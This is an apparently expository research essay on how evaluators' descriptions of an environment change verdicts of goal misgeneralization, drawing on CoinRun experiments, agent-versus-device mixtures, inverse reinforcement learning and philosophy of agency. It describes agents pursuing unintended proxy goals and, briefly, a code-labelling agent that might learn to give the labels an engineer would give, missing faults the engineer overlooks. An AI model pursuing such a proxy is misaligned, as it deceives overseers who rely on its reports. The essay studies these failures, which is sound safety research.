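# How the description of an environment changes verdicts of goal misgeneralization

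## What a verdict of goal misgeneralization says

Goal misgeneralization is a failure in which a machine-learning system keeps its skills in a new situation but uses them to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. Researchers at DeepMind coined the name, and the first experiments to show the failure in trained agents were published under that name in 2022. To report a case, an evaluator has to state what the designers wanted, what the system pursued instead, and what was new about the situation, and there is usually more than one reasonable way to word each of these. The evaluator's terms make up an environment description, which consists of the quantities that define a situation, the properties that group situations together, and the list of goals the system might be pursuing. A different but equally reasonable description sometimes reverses the verdict on the same system.

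### The agent that runs past the coin

The standard example comes from CoinRun, a simple video game. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues built it at OpenAI to test how well game-playing programs cope with levels they have not seen (*Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning*, 2018). A character starts at the far left of a level and a single coin lies at the far right, with fixed and moving obstacles between them. Touching an obstacle kills the character. A level ends when the character dies or takes the coin, or after 1,000 time steps.

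The player is an agent, a program that repeatedly observes its situation and chooses an action. Its policy is the rule it uses to choose, which in CoinRun is a neural network that takes a 64-by-64-pixel image and outputs a move. The state is the full condition of the game at one moment, including the positions and speeds of the character, the coin and the obstacles. A reward function assigns a number to what happens, and CoinRun's gives a fixed positive amount for the coin and nothing for anything else. In reinforcement learning, an algorithm adjusts the policy over millions of steps so that the agent collects more reward. A feature is a property that groups situations, such as "contains a coin" or "is at the right-hand end".

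Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels with the coin in its usual place, next to the wall at the right-hand end. They then tested the agents on levels where the coin was at a random spot within reach. Such a difference between training and testing situations is called a distribution shift. The agents still dodged the obstacles, but they generally ignored the coin and ran to the end of the level. Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Goal Misgeneralization*, got the same result with a different training algorithm.

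In training, the coin had always been at the right-hand end, so an agent that headed for either one earned full reward. "Reach the end" was a proxy, a goal that coincides with the intended one in training but can differ from it later.

### Incompetence and wrong rewards

An agent that does badly after a distribution shift may no longer be able to act competently. Langosco and colleagues count it as a capability failure when the CoinRun agent dies or gets stuck and so reaches neither the coin nor the end. Shah and colleagues show both a capability failure and goal misgeneralization in one agent, which had learned to visit coloured spheres in the right order by following an expert partner. When they turned the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map and acted incoherently. When they swapped the expert for a partner that visited the spheres in a wrong order, the agent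 skilfully followed it past every obstacle and collected repeated penalties. Only this second failure is goal misgeneralization, and it lowered the score much more than the first, since an agent that stood still or moved at random would usually have scored 0 or 1.

Goal misgeneralization also differs from misspecification, where the reward itself is wrong. A misspecified reward function rewards something the designers did not want, and the agent does it and scores high. In goal misgeneralization, the agent scores low on the same reward function that trained it. The feedback it received in training was correct but consistent with several goals. Shah and colleagues borrow a three-way distinction to make this precise: the ideal objective is what the designers have in mind, the design objective is what they build into training, and the revealed objective is what best describes the resulting behaviour.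 Misspecification is a gap between the ideal and design objectives, and goal misgeneralization is a gap between the design and revealed objectives.

The feedback in CoinRun is easy to check because it comes from code that would reward the agent for reaching the coin wherever it was. Human ratings are harder to check. Shah and colleagues describe a language model that gave harmful advice after training on such ratings, but they leave the case undecided because they could not establish whether the raters would have preferred the harmful answer.

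### What the evaluator has to choose

To judge from an agent's behavior that it pursued the wrong goal, an evaluator has to make five choices: how to word the intended goal, which candidate goals to compare, which features to vary in the test, which inputs to count as the agent's situation, and how much competence to require.

Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues described the goal of the game as to "collect the single coin that lies at the end of the level". Langosco and colleagues adapted a version from a later suite of games, presented in *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*, where Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues put the coin "at the far right of the level". Both descriptions name an object and a place, and as long as the coin never moved, nobody had to say which mattered. If the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, an agent that runs past it shows goal misgeneralization.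 If they wanted it to finish the level, in the usual platform-game sense of reaching the far end alive, the same run is a success. But "finish the level" can also mean making the level end, and apart from death and the time limit, only taking the coin does that, so on this reading the agent has failed. The reward function is good evidence that the designers wanted the agent to get the coin, since it rewards taking the coin and never rewards reaching the end. It isn't proof, because a designer who cared only about reaching the end could have put a coin there as a finishing post.

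The choice of candidate goals is less visible. Langosco and colleagues attribute to their agent the goal "move right", but concede that other goals might explain the behaviour equally well, such as heading for a tall, left-facing wall. They needed only one plausible unintended goal, and they are right that choosing between these two doesn't change the verdict, because the designers intended neither. The choice does change the attributed goal, and therefore any forecast of what the agent will do in a new environment. Under Shah and colleagues' definition, too, several goals can be consistent with one behaviour, and none of them has to be represented inside the network. In the formal definitions, the candidates are an explicit set of reward functions, and the verdict is calculated from that set.

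A test can reveal goal misgeneralization only if it varies the features that distinguish the intended goal from other goals. Cobbe, Klimov and colleagues tested their agents on thousands of new levels, and the better of their two network designs, trained on an unlimited supply of levels, solved about 98 per cent of them. By that measure, the agents generalized almost perfectly. But every new level had its coin at the end, so "get the coin" and "run to the end" required the same moves, and no number of such levels could have distinguished between the two goals.

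*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) classifies levels by whether an agent can pursue a proxy goal perfectly and still do badly at the intended one. In one example, a mouse runs through a maze where the cheese usually lies in the top-left corner. A level is "non-distinguishing" if every best way of pursuing the proxy (go to the corner) is also a best way of pursuing the intended goal (go to the cheese). It is "distinguishing" if some best way of going to the corner does badly at reaching the cheese. Which label applies depends on the pair of goals being compared. A CoinRun level with the coin halfway along distinguishes "coin" from "right-hand end", but it may not distinguish "right-hand end" from "wall".

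No test varies every feature of an environment. Shah and colleagues point out that many features stay fixed throughout training, such as the absence of a pandemic in a scheduling assistant's training data, and that behaviour may depend on any of them. More recent work moves away from a single verdict. Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents to seek an object of a given colour and shape in a maze, then placed them in mazes with two objects and recorded which object they reached first. They did this for 276 pairings, some with colours and shapes that never occurred in training. The result is a graded set of preferences, which is far more informative than "right goal" or "wrong goal", but it covers only colours and shapes because those were the features the experimenters varied.

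The verdict also depends on the agent's inputs. An evaluator describes CoinRun by the positions of the coin and the character, while the agent gets pixels. In the 2018 version, two small painted squares in the corner of the picture showed the character's speed; the later version leaves them out. A player needs to know its speed to act optimally, so a fatal jump that counts as a blunder in the first version may be a guess in the second for a network without memory. The agent with the coloured spheres is a clearer case. Its inputs included its own past reward, so it always had the information that it was on the wrong path. Without that input, following the partner would look like a reasonable bet.

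Published uses of "goal misgeneralization" differ most plainly in how much competence they require. Shah and colleagues require that the agent be capable of the intended goal in the test setting, and otherwise call the case a capability failure. Langosco and colleagues require low reward and goal-directed behaviour, but not this capability. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026), a thesis on policies in the form of readable decision trees, applies the label more loosely still. Its agent learned to cross a small grid with lava in it, always in the same layout. The tree showed that the agent had learned to follow the wall, by keeping an empty space on its left, and not to step into lava, but had not learned to get around lava. When the goal or the lava moved, the agent got stuck. The thesis calls this goal misgeneralization. In their CoinRun experiments, however, Langosco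 and colleagues counted getting stuck as a capability failure, and the stricter rule of Shah and colleagues suggests the same verdict here. A defender of the label could answer that the agent follows walls competently enough. Shah and colleagues do require that the attributed goal be a "non-trivial task", but nobody has fixed how hard a task must be before doing it counts as pursuing a goal.

### Three ways a verdict can change

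A new description can change the verdict on an agent in three ways, and the later sections sort their cases by them.

A change of description may be a relabelling, which alters words or units but no prediction about what the agent will do. Inverse reinforcement learning is the task of working out an agent's reward function from its behaviour. In *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin and Singh (2016) call two reward functions equivalent if both make the same policies optimal in every possible environment with the same states. Multiplying all rewards by a positive number, or adding the same amount to every state's reward, produces an equivalent function. Rewards of 1, 2, 3 and 4 for four states are therefore equivalent to rewards of 0, 1/3, 2/3 and 1. The rule about adding assumes that the agent goes on collecting rewards for ever. In a game that ends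 when the character takes a coin, a bonus for every step would give the agent a reason to delay taking it. No experiment can distinguish equivalent functions, because they give the agent the same incentives.

Relabelling in ordinary language is harder to spot. Langosco and colleagues write at one point that an agent might not recognize the coin when it lies elsewhere, and at another that the agent learned to move right. The first description sounds like a failure to perceive the coin, so an evaluator who took it literally might well record a capability failure rather than goal misgeneralization. If both descriptions predict the same moves in every level that anyone could build, the disagreement is only about what to call the agent's behavior.

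If two attributed goals predict different moves in some environment, they are rival hypotheses, and a test can distinguish them. Amin and Singh call this kind of ambiguity experimental, and they prove that an experimenter who can choose how the environment responds to actions can remove it with few environments. Their proof assumes that the agent acts optimally. Trained networks do not, so real tests yield frequencies and seldom give such a clear answer. In CoinRun, letting the character walk through the end wall distinguishes "move right" from "go to the wall", but the verdict of goal misgeneralization stands whichever goal the agent has. The hypothesis that the agent does head for coins but cannot make the jumps they now require would threaten the verdict itself. To test it, one could place the coin just above the agent's path, at a height the agent routinely clears. If the agent took the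 coin, the verdict would be in doubt.

The remaining way concerns the designers, and further tests on the agent do not address it. Langosco and colleagues trained another agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze, then offered it a yellow gem and a red diagonal line. It usually went for the gem. They call this goal misgeneralization on a condition: "If it is meant to collect lines and not gems". The test has already distinguished between the two candidate goals, and everyone can agree about what the agent did, but the verdict still depends on what the designers meant it to collect. Evidence of that has to come from their documents, the reward code, or the designers themselves. They may also have had no view, since someone who only ever put yellow lines in a maze would not have needed to decide between lines and yellow things.

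## Theory: how the list of candidate goals decides the verdict

An evaluator can change the list of candidate goals in a formal definition of goal misgeneralization and recalculate the verdict. If the list is long enough, no behaviour counts as goal-directed under the definition that Langosco and colleagues use, but all behaviour does under the one that Shah and colleagues use, unless the evaluator excludes some goals as trivial.

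### Agents and devices

Langosco and colleagues adapt a test that Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) proposed in *Agents and Devices*. The test compares two explanations of a trajectory, the record of what a system observed and did in one run. The system is either an agent, which chooses its moves to collect some reward, or a device, which follows a fixed rule from inputs to moves and has no goal. Orseau and colleagues treat the answer as relative to an observer, whose background knowledge is part of the calculation.

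The evaluator starts with a list of reward functions R and gives each a prior η_agt(R), a probability that it is the agent's goal before anyone looks at the run. For each R, the evaluator then works out p_agt(τ | R), the probability that an agent pursuing R would produce the trajectory τ. Devices d get the same treatment. Averaging over each list, with the priors as weights, gives the "agent mixture" and the "device mixture":

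p_agt(τ) = Σ p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R), summed over every candidate reward R

p_dev(τ) = Σ p_dev(τ | d) · η_dev(d), summed over every candidate device d

A policy shows goal misgeneralization if its reward in the test environment is low and p_agt(τ) is greater than p_dev(τ) on average over its trajectories there. If its reward is low but the device mixture explains the behaviour better, the policy shows a capability failure. The same calculation also attributes a goal to the policy, because the probability of each candidate goal R given the trajectory τ is proportional to p_agt(τ | R) · η_agt(R).

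Langosco and colleagues checked the definition in a 20-by-20 grid, where the possible moves are up, down, left and right. Their candidates were one reward function for each accessible square, giving a reward of 1 on that square and 0 elsewhere, plus one for the goal's actual location in that run. All had equal priors. The hypothetical agents received their row and column as input and took the best move except for random errors, with the error rate averaged over all values from 0 to 1. The devices received only the type of square in front of them (empty, wall, start or goal). The experimenters generated four kinds of path by rule, to imitate four ways a policy might generalize, and did not use a trained network.

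| Path | −log p_agt | −log p_dev | Probability of "agent" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal in its training position; the path leads there | 5.7 | 20.8 | 0.9999 |
| Goal moved; the path leads to the old position | 14.1 | 30 | 0.9999 |
| Start moved; the path wanders at random | 72 | 69 | 0.0674 |
| Goal moved; the path leads to the new position | 10.5 | 30.5 | 0.9999 |

A smaller number means a better explanation, so the path to the goal's old position is classified as the work of an agent and the random wandering as the work of a device. Because the first path also earned low reward, it counts as goal misgeneralization. Both classifications are right, but they depend partly on the list of candidate goals. The list included every accessible square, so a policy that went straight to a different, arbitrary square in each run would have been classified as an agent every time. The result for the wandering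 path is also close, since 72 and 69 differ by only 3. Equal priors over up to 400 squares can add as much as ln 400, or about 6, to the number for any single goal, so a much shorter list could in principle reverse that result.

Orseau and colleagues report such a reversal for one hand-made path. Their grid held four coloured balloons, each a candidate goal. The path led towards the magenta balloon but turned away before reaching it and went to the green one. If an agent must keep one goal throughout, −ln p_agt is 92.1, against 64.5 for devices, so the path looks like a device's. If the list also includes sequences of goals, with a small probability of switching at each step, the agent's figure drops to 30.3, so the path is almost certainly an agent's. Langosco and colleagues left out goal switching, so their version could classify an agent that changed goals halfway through a run as a capability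 failure.

Another path turned whenever it met a wall. It scored 20.1 as a device and 45.6 as an agent. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that an observer may be tempted to say the system "wants to avoid walls", but reply that a simple reflex explains the path without any such wish. They may well be right, but their list of goals contained only the four balloons, not avoiding walls. The calculation therefore shows that the reflex explains the path better than those four goals do, but not whether it explains the path better than a goal of avoiding walls would.

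The calculation quickly becomes impossible as environments get larger, and Langosco and colleagues acknowledge that a useful prior over goals is generally hard to define. They did not compute the mixtures for CoinRun and instead based their verdict on watching the agent and informally comparing a few goals. The formula shows the unstated assumptions behind such a comparison.

### A corridor with four lists

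A small worked example shows how much the list alone can change the verdict. An agent starts in the middle of a corridor five squares long. The coin was at the right end in training but is at the left end in the test, where the agent steps right twice. Suppose a goal-seeker steps towards its goal with probability 0.9 and away from it with probability 0.1. Suppose also that the only device on the list moves at random, so it makes any given pair of steps with probability 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25.

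With "coin" as the only candidate goal, the probability of two steps to the right is 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01. The random device gives them a probability of 0.25, so the verdict is capability failure. Suppose the list also includes "right end" and each goal has a prior of one half. An agent seeking the right end would take these two steps with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81, so the mixture gives them 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.81 = 0.41. This exceeds 0.25, so the verdict on the same two steps becomes goal misgeneralization, and the probability that the agent's goal is "right end" is about 99 per cent. If the designers had intended the agent to finish the level at the right end, its reward would not be low and there would be no failure to classify.

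Adding goals can also reverse the verdict. If a door and a key to the left of the agent also count as candidate goals, there are four goals, each with a prior of one quarter. Three of them each give the run a probability of 0.01, so the mixture falls to 0.21, below the device's 0.25, and the agent is again judged incompetent. This reversal isn't very troubling, because further evidence removes it. In a longer corridor, a third step to the right would give 0.18 for the agent mixture against 0.125 for the device. Each step multiplies the right-end-seeker's probability by 0.9 and the device's by only 0.5, while the right-end-seeker's prior stays at one quarter.

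If an evaluator treats every possible history as a candidate goal and weights them all equally, no amount of evidence will show that an agent is goal-directed. With two steps there are four possible histories, each with a prior of one quarter. Suppose an agent pursuing a history gets each step of it right with probability 0.9. Whatever the agent does, one candidate matches both steps (likelihood 0.81), two match one step (0.09 each) and one matches neither (0.01). These likelihoods add up to 1, so the mixture is exactly 0.25 for any behaviour. This equals the device's 0.25, so no behaviour counts as goal-directed. With three steps there are eight histories and both probabilities are 0.125, and they remain equal for runs of any length. To break the tie, the evaluator has to give some histories more weight than others, for instance because they have shorter descriptions.

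The list of devices matters as much. If the evaluator adds a device that always steps right, with the same prior as the random one, the device mixture rises to (0.25 + 1)/2 = 0.625. This exceeds 0.41, so the verdict returns to capability failure. "Move right" is the goal that Langosco and colleagues attribute to their CoinRun agent, so an evaluator of that agent also has to choose between a goal and a reflex. In *CoinRun*, Armstrong, Maranhão and colleagues (2023) compared a trained agent with a program that picked at random among moving right, right and up, and right and down. With the coin in random places, the program took it in 55.5 per cent of levels and the trained agent in 59.1 per cent. They think the agent's small lead could come from avoiding monsters and lava and not getting stuck. How often each took the coin is therefore weak evidence about whether the trained agent had a goal.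 Its skill at getting past obstacles is better evidence, provided the list of devices includes reflexes that can jump.

### Definitions that need only one rival goal

Shah and colleagues define goal misgeneralization without priors or mixtures. They call a model capable of a task in a given setting if it needs only a little tuning, compared with learning the task from scratch, to do the task well there. Tuning can mean rewording the instructions to a language model or training a network further on a small amount of data. They call a model's behaviour consistent with a goal if one can view the model, without any tuning, as doing the corresponding task well. Goal misgeneralization occurs when, in the test setting, the model is capable of the intended task but its behaviour is consistent with some other goal and not with the intended one.

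To apply this to the corridor, an evaluator would train the agent briefly with the coin on the left. If the agent soon learned to fetch the coin, it was capable, and walking right was goal misgeneralization. If it needed as much training as an untrained network, the verdict would be capability failure, even if it had walked right smoothly. This test doesn't use the agent mixture, so the two definitions can disagree about the same agent. Shah and colleagues call their account of capability provisional, and it leaves the evaluator to decide how much tuning to allow.

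The candidate list affects whether behaviour meets the requirement to fit "some other goal", and a long list has the opposite effect here from the one in the corridor. If the list contains "do exactly what the agent did", the requirement always holds, and every capable agent that neglects the intended goal has misgeneralized. The capability test limits this effect because it does not depend on the rival goals, so an agent that fails it remains a capability failure however many goals the evaluator admits. Shah and colleagues also limit it by requiring that the other goal in their examples be a non-trivial task.

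The set of goals that fit an agent's behavior can change with the setting, so Shah and colleagues remark that "there is no unique revealed objective". In CoinRun, moving the coin rules out "get the coin" but leaves the goals of reaching the right-hand end and reaching the wall. The design objective is then compared with a set of revealed objectives, and the verdict of goal misgeneralization holds as long as that set excludes the intended goal.

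Armstrong and colleagues give a stricter-looking formula. An agent with true reward R undergoes goal misgeneralization if, for some other reward R′, it behaves roughly like a maximizer of R′ in both training and test environments, and a maximizer of R would also behave this way in training but not in the test. Because R′ must fit the training behaviour too, an evaluator can't invent a goal that fits only the test. But the formula puts no other limit on R′. For example, R′ could be 1 whenever the agent takes the action its own policy prescribes and 0 otherwise. The agent maximizes that reward everywhere, so an agent that succeeded in training and then got stuck against a wall in the test would count as a case of goal misgeneralization. Armstrong and colleagues say in their text that the agent must continue "to act capably", but the formula omits this condition.

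In practice they worked with a list of two candidate goals. Their algorithm used new levels, where it received no reward, to produce two candidate reward functions, one for getting the coin and one for getting to the right-hand end. It could then show a person an image typical of each, and the person's choice supplied one bit of information. After further training on the chosen reward, the agent took the coin in 71.7 per cent of test levels, compared with 65.4 per cent for an agent that maximized the average of the two rewards without a person's choice. One bit was enough to identify the intended goal because it was one of only two candidates.

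### Rewards that fit everything

Inverse reinforcement learning met the same difficulty two decades earlier. A theorem that Ng and Russell published in 2000, and that Amin and Singh restate, gives the exact condition for an observed policy π to be optimal under a reward function R. For every available action a,

(P_π − P_a)(I − γP_π)⁻¹R ≥ 0

Here R lists the reward for each state. P_π and P_a are tables of the probabilities of moving between states under the policy and under action a. I is the identity matrix, and γ is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The condition means that the agent would not gain in any state by taking action a once and then returning to its policy.

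If every reward is zero, every policy is optimal, because the agent gets nothing whatever it does. The zero reward therefore satisfies the optimality inequalities from every environment. No experiment can exclude it, so an evaluator has to do so by assumption. Amin and Singh require a method to find the right reward only when the true reward is not constant. This assumption is mild, but it is necessary for a definition that requires only "some other goal". The mixture definition works without it, because an agent with zero reward would move at random, and the zero reward would explain a run no better than a random device does.

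Amin and Singh classify the zero reward, along with changes of scale and constant, as "representational unidentifiability". Well-chosen environments remove the other kind, which they call experimental. The reward functions that fit one environment form a region with flat sides, and a second environment removes part of that region. If the experimenter can choose any environment, the number needed grows only with the logarithm of d/ε, where d is the number of states and ε is the permitted error. When the choice is limited to a fixed set, picking the most informative environment each time does nearly as well as the best possible plan, but the set may not contain an environment that distinguishes the remaining reward functions.

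These results assume a fixed set of states. Suppose an evaluator describes CoinRun by the character's position alone. A reward function on those states can assign reward for being at the right-hand end, but not for touching a coin whose position varies, because the description omits the coin's position. Experiments can identify a goal only from among those that the state variables can express. To discover that an agent seeks coins, the evaluator must therefore add the coin's position to the state before choosing test levels.

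### When the agent may be bad at getting what it wants

Amin and Singh assume that the agent acts optimally. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, drop that assumption, and choosing the environments then no longer helps identify the reward function. Their argument is about human preferences but applies to any agent of unknown competence. They split an agent into a reward function R and a planner p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes all the agent's errors and biases. A pair (p, R) is compatible with the observed policy π if p(R) = π.

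For any policy π and any reward function, some compatible planner exists, because a planner can ignore the reward function it receives and always output π. The agent in the corridor might be competently seeking the right-hand end or incompetently seeking the coin, and its steps fit both accounts. More observation wouldn't show which account is right, because Armstrong and Mindermann already assume that the observer knows the entire policy and the environment perfectly.

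Armstrong and Mindermann argue that preferring the simplest account favours the wrong pairs. They measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of a thing. Running a planner on its reward function yields the policy, and the instruction to do so is short, so no compatible pair can be much simpler than the policy itself. But several absurd pairs are hardly more complex than the policy, because a short program can build them from π. One combines the zero reward with a planner that always outputs π. Another combines a planner that maximises immediate reward with a reward function that gives 1 for whatever π does. A sensible account, with real preferences and a realistic set of biases, contains information that the policy alone doesn't, and they argue that it will be more complex.

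Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a goal from its opposite. If we reverse the sign of the reward in any compatible pair and change the planner so that it reverses the sign again before planning, the policy stays the same and the program is only slightly longer. Judged by simplicity, "seeks the coin skilfully" and "hates the coin and plans perversely" are about equally good explanations.

The argument has a weakness, acknowledged in the paper. Program length depends on the programming language, and one can contrive a language in which the sensible pair has the shortest program. The results hold for "reasonable" languages, but there is no agreed definition of "reasonable". This isn't enough to rescue simplicity as a tiebreaker, though, because someone would already have to know the right answer to contrive a language that favours it.

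To recover an answer, the evaluator has to assume something about the planner or the reward that observation can't supply. Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions normative. The gridworld check makes one when it assumes that its agents take the best move apart from random errors. This assumption is easier to defend for a trained network than for a person, because the evaluator can watch the network do well in training. The defence is weaker after a distribution shift, because the verdict then has to settle whether the agent is still competent as well as what its goal is. An evaluator who assumes competence to infer the goal has already assumed part of the answer. Independent evidence of skill, such as the agent clearing obstacles on the way to either goal, helps to avoid this circularity.

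### Scoring goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024) replace the choice between agent and device with a score. Their "maximum entropy goal-directedness" measures how much assuming that a system pursues a given utility function, a numerical ranking of outcomes, improves predictions of its decisions over random guessing. For each level of success the system could attain, they find the most random policy that attains it. They then pick the one that best predicts the system's behaviour and subtract the score of a uniform guess from that policy's score.

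MacDermott and colleagues give the example of a mouse with cheese to its left or right, each equally likely. If the mouse goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, the best prediction has an average log-probability of −0.50. Guessing at random gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes to the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for one choice between two options. A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69, because the cheese predicts its movements equally well. They mention that such a mouse could be given a negative score, but don't do this, for simplicity. A high score for "cheese" therefore shows that the cheese matters to the mouse's behaviour, but not that the mouse is trying to reach it.

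When the evaluator doesn't know the utility function, the score is the highest that any function on the list achieves. Adding a candidate can raise this maximum but never lower it, whereas adding a poor candidate to a Bayesian mixture dilutes the others. The effect appears in a small gridworld where MacDermott and colleagues widened the goal region from one square to four and computed the best policy for each width. The score for the true reward fell as the region grew, because more policies succeed at an easy task and success is therefore weaker evidence that a policy is aiming for the goal. The score over all utility functions that a small neural network could represent stayed high, because the best policy always went to the nearest goal squares and so looked like strong pursuit of those squares only. An evaluator with the longer list would attribute a narrower goal than the one the policy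 was optimized for. Blocking the nearest squares would show which goal better predicts the policy's behavior.

If the list of utility functions is rich enough, every deterministic policy gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this by leaving out the actions and scoring only with respect to other variables, such as states. Another option is to penalize complicated utility functions. Leaving out the actions isn't always enough. In the five-square corridor, each of the four two-step histories is the single best one under some assignment of values to the squares. For example, stepping right and then back to the middle is best if the fourth square is worth 1, the middle square 0.5 and the others 0.

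The score may be misleadingly low if the system pursues something the evaluator didn't think to measure. It can also change when a variable has two possible values instead of many. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that the score measures the evidence a set of variables provides, and that a low score does not prove that a system has no goals. They suggest that interventions might separate true goals from spurious ones, since a true goal should still predict behaviour after a distribution shift, but they leave this to future work. Their measure covers one distribution at a time, and two almost identical policies can get very different scores if their first moves take them to different parts of the environment.

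### Goals that training cannot separate

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, include distribution shifts in their definition of an ambiguous environment. They describe an environment as a network of variables with arrows for causal influence, and a distribution shift as an intervention that changes how some variables behave. An environment is ambiguous between two utility functions if both have the same set of optimal policies under every training distribution. The corridor is ambiguous between "coin" and "right end" if the coin is always at the right-hand end during training. Adding one training distribution with the coin on the left removes the ambiguity.

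In their terms, an agent misgeneralizes if it acts optimally for the training objective in training but, under new distributions, acts optimally for some other utility function and does very badly on the training objective. They prove that a training method may produce such an agent if two conditions hold: the environment is ambiguous between the training objective and a goal that diverges substantially from it elsewhere, and the method may produce any agent that is optimal in training. The proof doesn't estimate how likely this is. It points to two remedies: adding training distributions under which the two goals call for different behaviour, or using a method that favours some capable agents over others, for instance by examining their internals.

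Requiring ambiguous goals to have the same set of optimal policies rules out the zero reward, which makes every policy optimal, as a rival to any objective that some policies fail. The definition of misgeneralization has no such requirement. A constant utility function makes any behaviour optimal, so an agent that merely broke down under the new distribution would satisfy the definition. An evaluator can fix this by admitting only rival goals that were ambiguous with the objective in training, but that rule is too strict for some real cases. Langosco and colleagues found that a maze agent still headed for the corner even when the cheese in training had been only somewhere near it, which meant that going to the corner was no longer quite optimal in training.

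Whether an environment counts as ambiguous depends on which goals its variables can express. Friedl and colleagues consider an agent that learns to label computer code as correct or incorrect from a human engineer's judgements. If the engineer makes no mistakes in training, the goals "give the correct label" and "give the label the engineer would give" have the same optimal policies there. They differ only on code whose faults the engineer would miss. An evaluator who leaves the engineer's judgement out of the model of the environment can't express the second goal, so they will find no ambiguity, even though the agent and its training are the same.

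Friedl and colleagues assume that the developers and the agent share one set of variables. They set aside the case of an agent whose concepts have no counterpart in the developers' terms. The goal such an agent pursues may be missing from every list of candidate goals the developers could write.

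## Philosophy: is any description of the environment the right one?

Developers who lack the terms to state an agent's goal have described the environment wrongly only if some descriptions are better than others. Some writers doubt that any are, and hold that anyone who attributes a goal to a system makes choices that another observer could reasonably make differently. Others think that certain features of the world are privileged and that a good description uses those. The philosopher Daniel Dennett proposed a more practical standard, on which a description is justified if it predicts what the system will do. "The agent learned the wrong goal" means something different on each view, and it can be true on one and false on another.

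### Goals relative to an observer

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that nobody can determine whether a system is an agent without first making four choices, which together they call a reference frame. They adapt an account on which an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behaviour to that goal. They argue that whether a system meets each condition depends on a choice that nothing about the system determines.

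*On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary* (Jiang, 2019) discusses programs that play video games, which usually receive a shrunken copy of the screen. An analyst can treat the shrinking as part of the environment or as the agent's first step. The program runs identically either way, but the choice changes some of the quantities that theorists compute, as a small extension of Jiang's example shows. In it, two screens, A and B, appear equally often and look identical once shrunk. Pressing left earns 1 on screen A and 0 on screen B, and pressing right earns the reverse. An agent that sees only the shrunken picture averages one half whatever it does. If the shrinking belongs to the agent, the best policy for the environment earns 1 every time, so the agent looks incompetent. If the shrinking belongs to the environment, no policy can average more than one half, so the agent is already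 optimal.

Jiang points out that the optimal policy and its expected reward depend on the boundary, but that the average reward of a fixed policy doesn't, since anyone can measure it by running the policy many times. So if an agent scored 3 out of 10, a different choice of boundary may change whether it could have scored 10, but not the 3 it did score.

Abel and colleagues decide whether a system is the source of its own actions using a test from *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022), which counts a system as an agent if it would change its policy on learning that its actions had different effects. The paper's example is a mouse on ice that chooses left or right, slips the wrong way a quarter of the time, and usually finds cheese on the right. If an experimenter starts putting the cheese mostly on the left and the mouse has a chance to learn this, it changes its choice,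 so it is an agent. A rock blocking a pipe is not an agent, because it would do nothing different if the pipe were wider.

The same method can label different variables as the mouse's goal, depending on which variables the modeller includes. It labels the cheese as the goal if the cheese is in the model, but labels the mouse's position as the goal if the modeller omits the cheese and keeps the position. Omitting one variable thus changes the verdict from "wants the cheese" to "wants to be on the right", which is almost the same as the disagreement about CoinRun.

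The level of detail in a model can even change how many agents it contains. Many reinforcement-learning systems combine an "actor", which chooses moves, with a "critic", which predicts how much reward each move will bring. Kenton and colleagues find two agents in a detailed model of such a system, an actor that tries to choose moves for which the critic predicts high reward and a critic that tries to predict accurately. In a coarser model, they find one agent that tries to influence the reward. They regard both models as accurate.

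Their definition also has an odd consequence for trained game-players. They generally don't count a network as an agent once its training has ended, because it would not change its policy if its actions began to have different effects. They do count the network together with its training process, because that combination would have produced a different policy in a different environment. In CoinRun, the combined system's goal is the coin, since the algorithm rewards taking coins and the system therefore responds to where they are. Under this definition, the frozen network alone has neither a right goal nor a wrong one. MacDermott and colleagues object that the definition gives only a yes-or-no answer, and that the modeller must decide by hand which variables stand for events and which for the rules behind them.

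Abel and colleagues point out that any system with outputs fits some goal. A broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees fits the goal of setting it to 20 degrees, and a rock fits the goal of rolling downhill. The zero reward is the extreme case, because every behavior fits it. An observer needs a further principle to separate meaningful goals from these. Adaptation raises a similar difficulty. A policy that always responds to the same image with the same move is adaptive if any change in output counts as adaptation, but fixed if only a change in its rule counts.

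Abel and colleagues go further than their argument supports when they call these choices arbitrary. A verdict can depend on a choice even if some choices are better than others, and they themselves ask which principles could justify one frame over another, with predictive power as a candidate. They take the term "reference frame" from physics, which has exact rules for converting measurements between frames, but they leave the corresponding mathematics to later work. Their argument does make it plausible that a verdict of goal misgeneralization is incomplete until the evaluator states the boundary, the variables and the standard for a meaningful goal.

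Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, go further and conclude that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Much of their case concerns how finely to specify a goal. A mouse that heads for some cheese may want this piece or any piece, to eat now or to keep for later, or it may only want to stop being hungry. It might accept cream cheese, or ignore cheese in a different grid. They also ask whether legal rights to the cheese would satisfy a mouse whose goal is to obtain it. More generally, they ask how to distinguish the goal of bringing about certain conditions from the goal of bringing about those conditions plus one more.

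An experimenter could answer most of these questions by swapping the cheese, delaying the meal or feeding the mouse beforehand. The candidate goals are rival hypotheses, and the only difficulty is that someone can always add a condition nobody has tested. Every attributed goal is therefore provisional, like any other generalization from evidence, but it isn't a matter of taste. The question about legal rights is different because nothing a mouse does could depend on them, so it is a question about what the word "obtain" means.

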